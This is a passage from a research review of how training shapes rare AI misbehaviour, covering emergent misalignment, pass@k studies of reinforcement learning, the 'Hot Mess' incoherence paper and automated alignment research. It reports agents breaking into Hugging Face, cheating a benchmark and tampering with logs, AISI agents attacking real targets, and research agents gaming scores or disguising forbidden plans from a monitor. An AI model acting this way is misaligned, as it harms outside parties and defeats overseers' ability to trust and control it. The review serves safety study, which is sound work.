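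With such a cut-off, a moderate shift in the average score can greatly multiply the share of answers that fall below it. Suppose that alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that training lowers the average from 60 to 40. The share of answers below 30 rises from 0.13% to 16%, more than a hundredfold, and the share below 10 rises from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 740. Alternatively, training might have left most answers unchanged and switched 16% of them to a malicious character. Both explanations fit the same rate of answers below 30 but predict quite different rates of worse behaviour, so researchers would need the whole distribution of scores to tell them apart.

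Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, object that most studies reuse the original small set of questions, and that the results are sensitive to the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The usual test can also confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. Their benchmark measures eight misaligned behaviours separately, before and after fine-tuning. They applied it to eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become more common.

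*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect but found it brittle. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of that came from a difference in the datasets' response lengths. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into and out of misalignment. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim, which Betley and colleagues also review, that a little benign training notably reduces the problem.

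Fine-tuning on ordinary text can also affect the code a model writes. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI-written code, fine-tuned models on online comments and counted the vulnerabilities in the programs they wrote afterwards. Hostile comments raised the number by 34%, more than twice the effect of benign ones, although the programs still worked. A 34% increase makes vulnerabilities only 0.4 bits less rare. There is good evidence that training on one task can affect behaviour on another, but the size of the effect varies enormously.

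### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Fine-tuning on flawed code gives the model examples to copy, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward successes that appear among the model's own attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only raises the frequency of solutions they could already produce. The rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program passed its tests.

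The measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With a large $k$, it also counts problems that the model rarely solves.

In an invented example, a base model solves each of 100 problems with a probability of 5%. After training, it solves 80 of them with a probability of 90%, but the other 20 with a probability of 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
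|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

Yue and colleagues found curves that cross in this way when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. As training went on, success with one attempt rose, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

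A model may reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the answers to the hardest problems in one set, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 of these and produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24. The trained model also solved 25 and produced at least one sound chain for 23. The base model gave reasonable probabilities to the reasoning that the trained models used, and the researchers concluded that training had mostly redistributed probability among existing solutions.

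As Yue and colleagues point out, the claim that training stays within what the base model can do is meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts, $k$, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. A behaviour that appears within 1,000 attempts has at most about 10 bits of rarity. Their sampling also dropped the least likely tokens at each step, which together held up to 5% of the probability. This is sensible for testing mathematics, but it could hide a dangerous answer that begins with an unlikely word.

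*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a different training scheme does extend the boundary. The scheme uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then consolidates the new reasoning with reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for several model families. But the new reasoning may come from the teacher, which weakens the result as an objection to Yue and colleagues. They had already found that *distillation*, training on a stronger model's answers, could add abilities that the base model lacked. They also suggest that longer training and interaction over many turns might go further than the methods they tested, so their result may not hold for agents trained that way.

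If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies behaviour the base model already produces, sampling that model heavily can give useful warning. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 64% chance of appearing in 1,024 samples, and training that rewards it could make it nearly certain. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 2^33 (33 bits of rarity) would be much safer, because it would have only about a 0.1% chance of occurring even once in 10 million training attempts, and training can't reward what never occurs. But if parts of the behaviour earn rewards separately, training could build it up one part at a time. The behaviour could also become common as a side effect of something else that training favours, as in emergent misalignment.

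If training can go well beyond the base model, a behaviour's rarity in the base model is weak evidence of what the finished system will do. Either way, pass@k counts correct answers, and the crossing curves show that reinforcement learning makes some correct answers rarer. It may also make unrewarded dangerous behaviour rarer, but Yue and colleagues did not measure this.

### Agents that left their tasks

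In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI in total.

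About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part, saying the activity was malicious, according to an extract in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. A commenter there also criticised the restrictive terms on which OpenAI gave the investigators access.

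The agents read one another's messages, so they did not act independently, and 58% (700 of 1,200) is not a reliable estimate of how often such agents attack a company. If each agent had a 1 in 1,200 chance of starting an attack and most of the others would follow, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,200 started one, and the result would then look much like the one observed.

The UK's AISI had a smaller incident that same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains, so the agents didn't break out of anything. According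 to the technical report, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed, AISI knows of no resulting harm, and it is unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

Misbehaviour occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably lie between about 4% and 15%. They may not have been fully independent, because some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The 8% is also an average across seven models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with misbehaviour were Mythos 5's. If each model had an equal share of the runs, about 17, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about half of its runs.

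Neither incident shows what effect training had, because no one knows how often the same models would have acted this way before it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and to examine how the agents' motives arose from training and deployment. Rerunning the same tasks on copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training would help show whether training changed the behaviour. For now, the incidents establish that this kind of behaviour isn't rare in some capable models on some tasks with the filters off, but not that it was rare before.

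### Scattered failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a more hopeful reading of how capable systems fail. Working mostly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They split the average error on a task into two parts,

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

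Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is zero for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, and close to one for a model whose wrong answers scatter around the right one.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about risky behaviour, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance between attempts. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so to control for difficulty they also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The share of error from variance was higher in the longer half, although accuracy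 was about the same. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Part of its case is an argument from rarity, of the kind that selection undermines. On this argument, systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so nobody should expect an AI to be one without considerable effort. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM replies, partly by quoting Claude, that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero. Developers train systems to do that, and they also train them to pursue long tasks effectively. This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect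 the paper's measurements.

RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent while making almost no errors. The measure has a related problem with rare harm. Suppose a model does harm with probability $p$ each time it gets a certain request, and count harm as 1 and no harm as 0. The average squared error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $1-p$. For a one-in-a-million failure that is 99.9999%, even if every such failure is a carefully planned attempt to seize power. A model that always does harm when it sees a password scores zero. The measure therefore distinguishes failures that occur in few of the answers to the same input from failures that occur on few inputs, but it doesn't detect whether the failures are planned.

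One of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism and said that the writing had overstated some implications for superintelligence, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Another researcher, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the approach because he expects measured trends in the components of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

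*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of shorter and longer attempts. For many questions, a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the answer options than a short one can, so the extra scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

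Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries about regulators who might rely on the conclusion. A model can give consistent answers, pass every routine check and still drift gradually away from the truth, and a measure that needs known right answers can't follow it into open-ended work. (Kinne has founded a venture based on a method for detecting such drift.)

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious flaws in the objective, and they acknowledge this as a limit of their experiments. If the training objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because capable models will pursue the wrong objective accurately. The experiments did not test that case, which is the one that matters most for a proxy reward.

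One advantage of scattered failures is that a developer can average them away. When the researchers combined several answers from one OpenAI model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. But averaging requires repeated attempts, and an agent usually can't undo an action to average it with others. A best-of-n system also benefits from scatter only if its score favours good answers, since a system with a bad score can pick worse answers from a more varied set.

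### Training that makes failures rarer

Selection can also make models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's scores on three to five safety tests and tried again. The rules disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

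For each test, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}.$$

If the score is the share of harmless answers, achieving a fraction $c$ of the possible improvement multiplies the failure rate by $1-c$. Achieving half of the possible improvement adds one bit of rarity, and achieving 90% adds 3.3 bits. One run on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, achieved 29%, or about half a bit. These gains help against common failures, but they are far smaller than the 33 bits in the coin example.

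The winning method was the best of roughly 150, so the winner's curse applies. If all 150 were equally good, the top score would be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. Chen and colleagues admit this bias and checked the results in other ways. The leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a test that the agents had never seen. It usually also beat the untrained model in conversations with an automated auditor, a test not used to choose the method. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for one test alone, the improvement didn't carry over.

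The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had offered ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released.

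Searching for safer methods is also a form of selection, and the agents doing the search sometimes cheated. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, it copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one cheat reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method. If cheats were independent and always scored highest, the best of 150 attempts would be a cheat about 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

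Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even without cheating, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. Chen and colleagues avoided such tasks by choosing failures that already had tests. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

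The paper lists unknown and rare failures as a gap in its method, because an agent has no measurement to improve when no test detects the failure. A training method could therefore make one failure ten times rarer while making another, too rare for the tests to detect, a thousand times more common.
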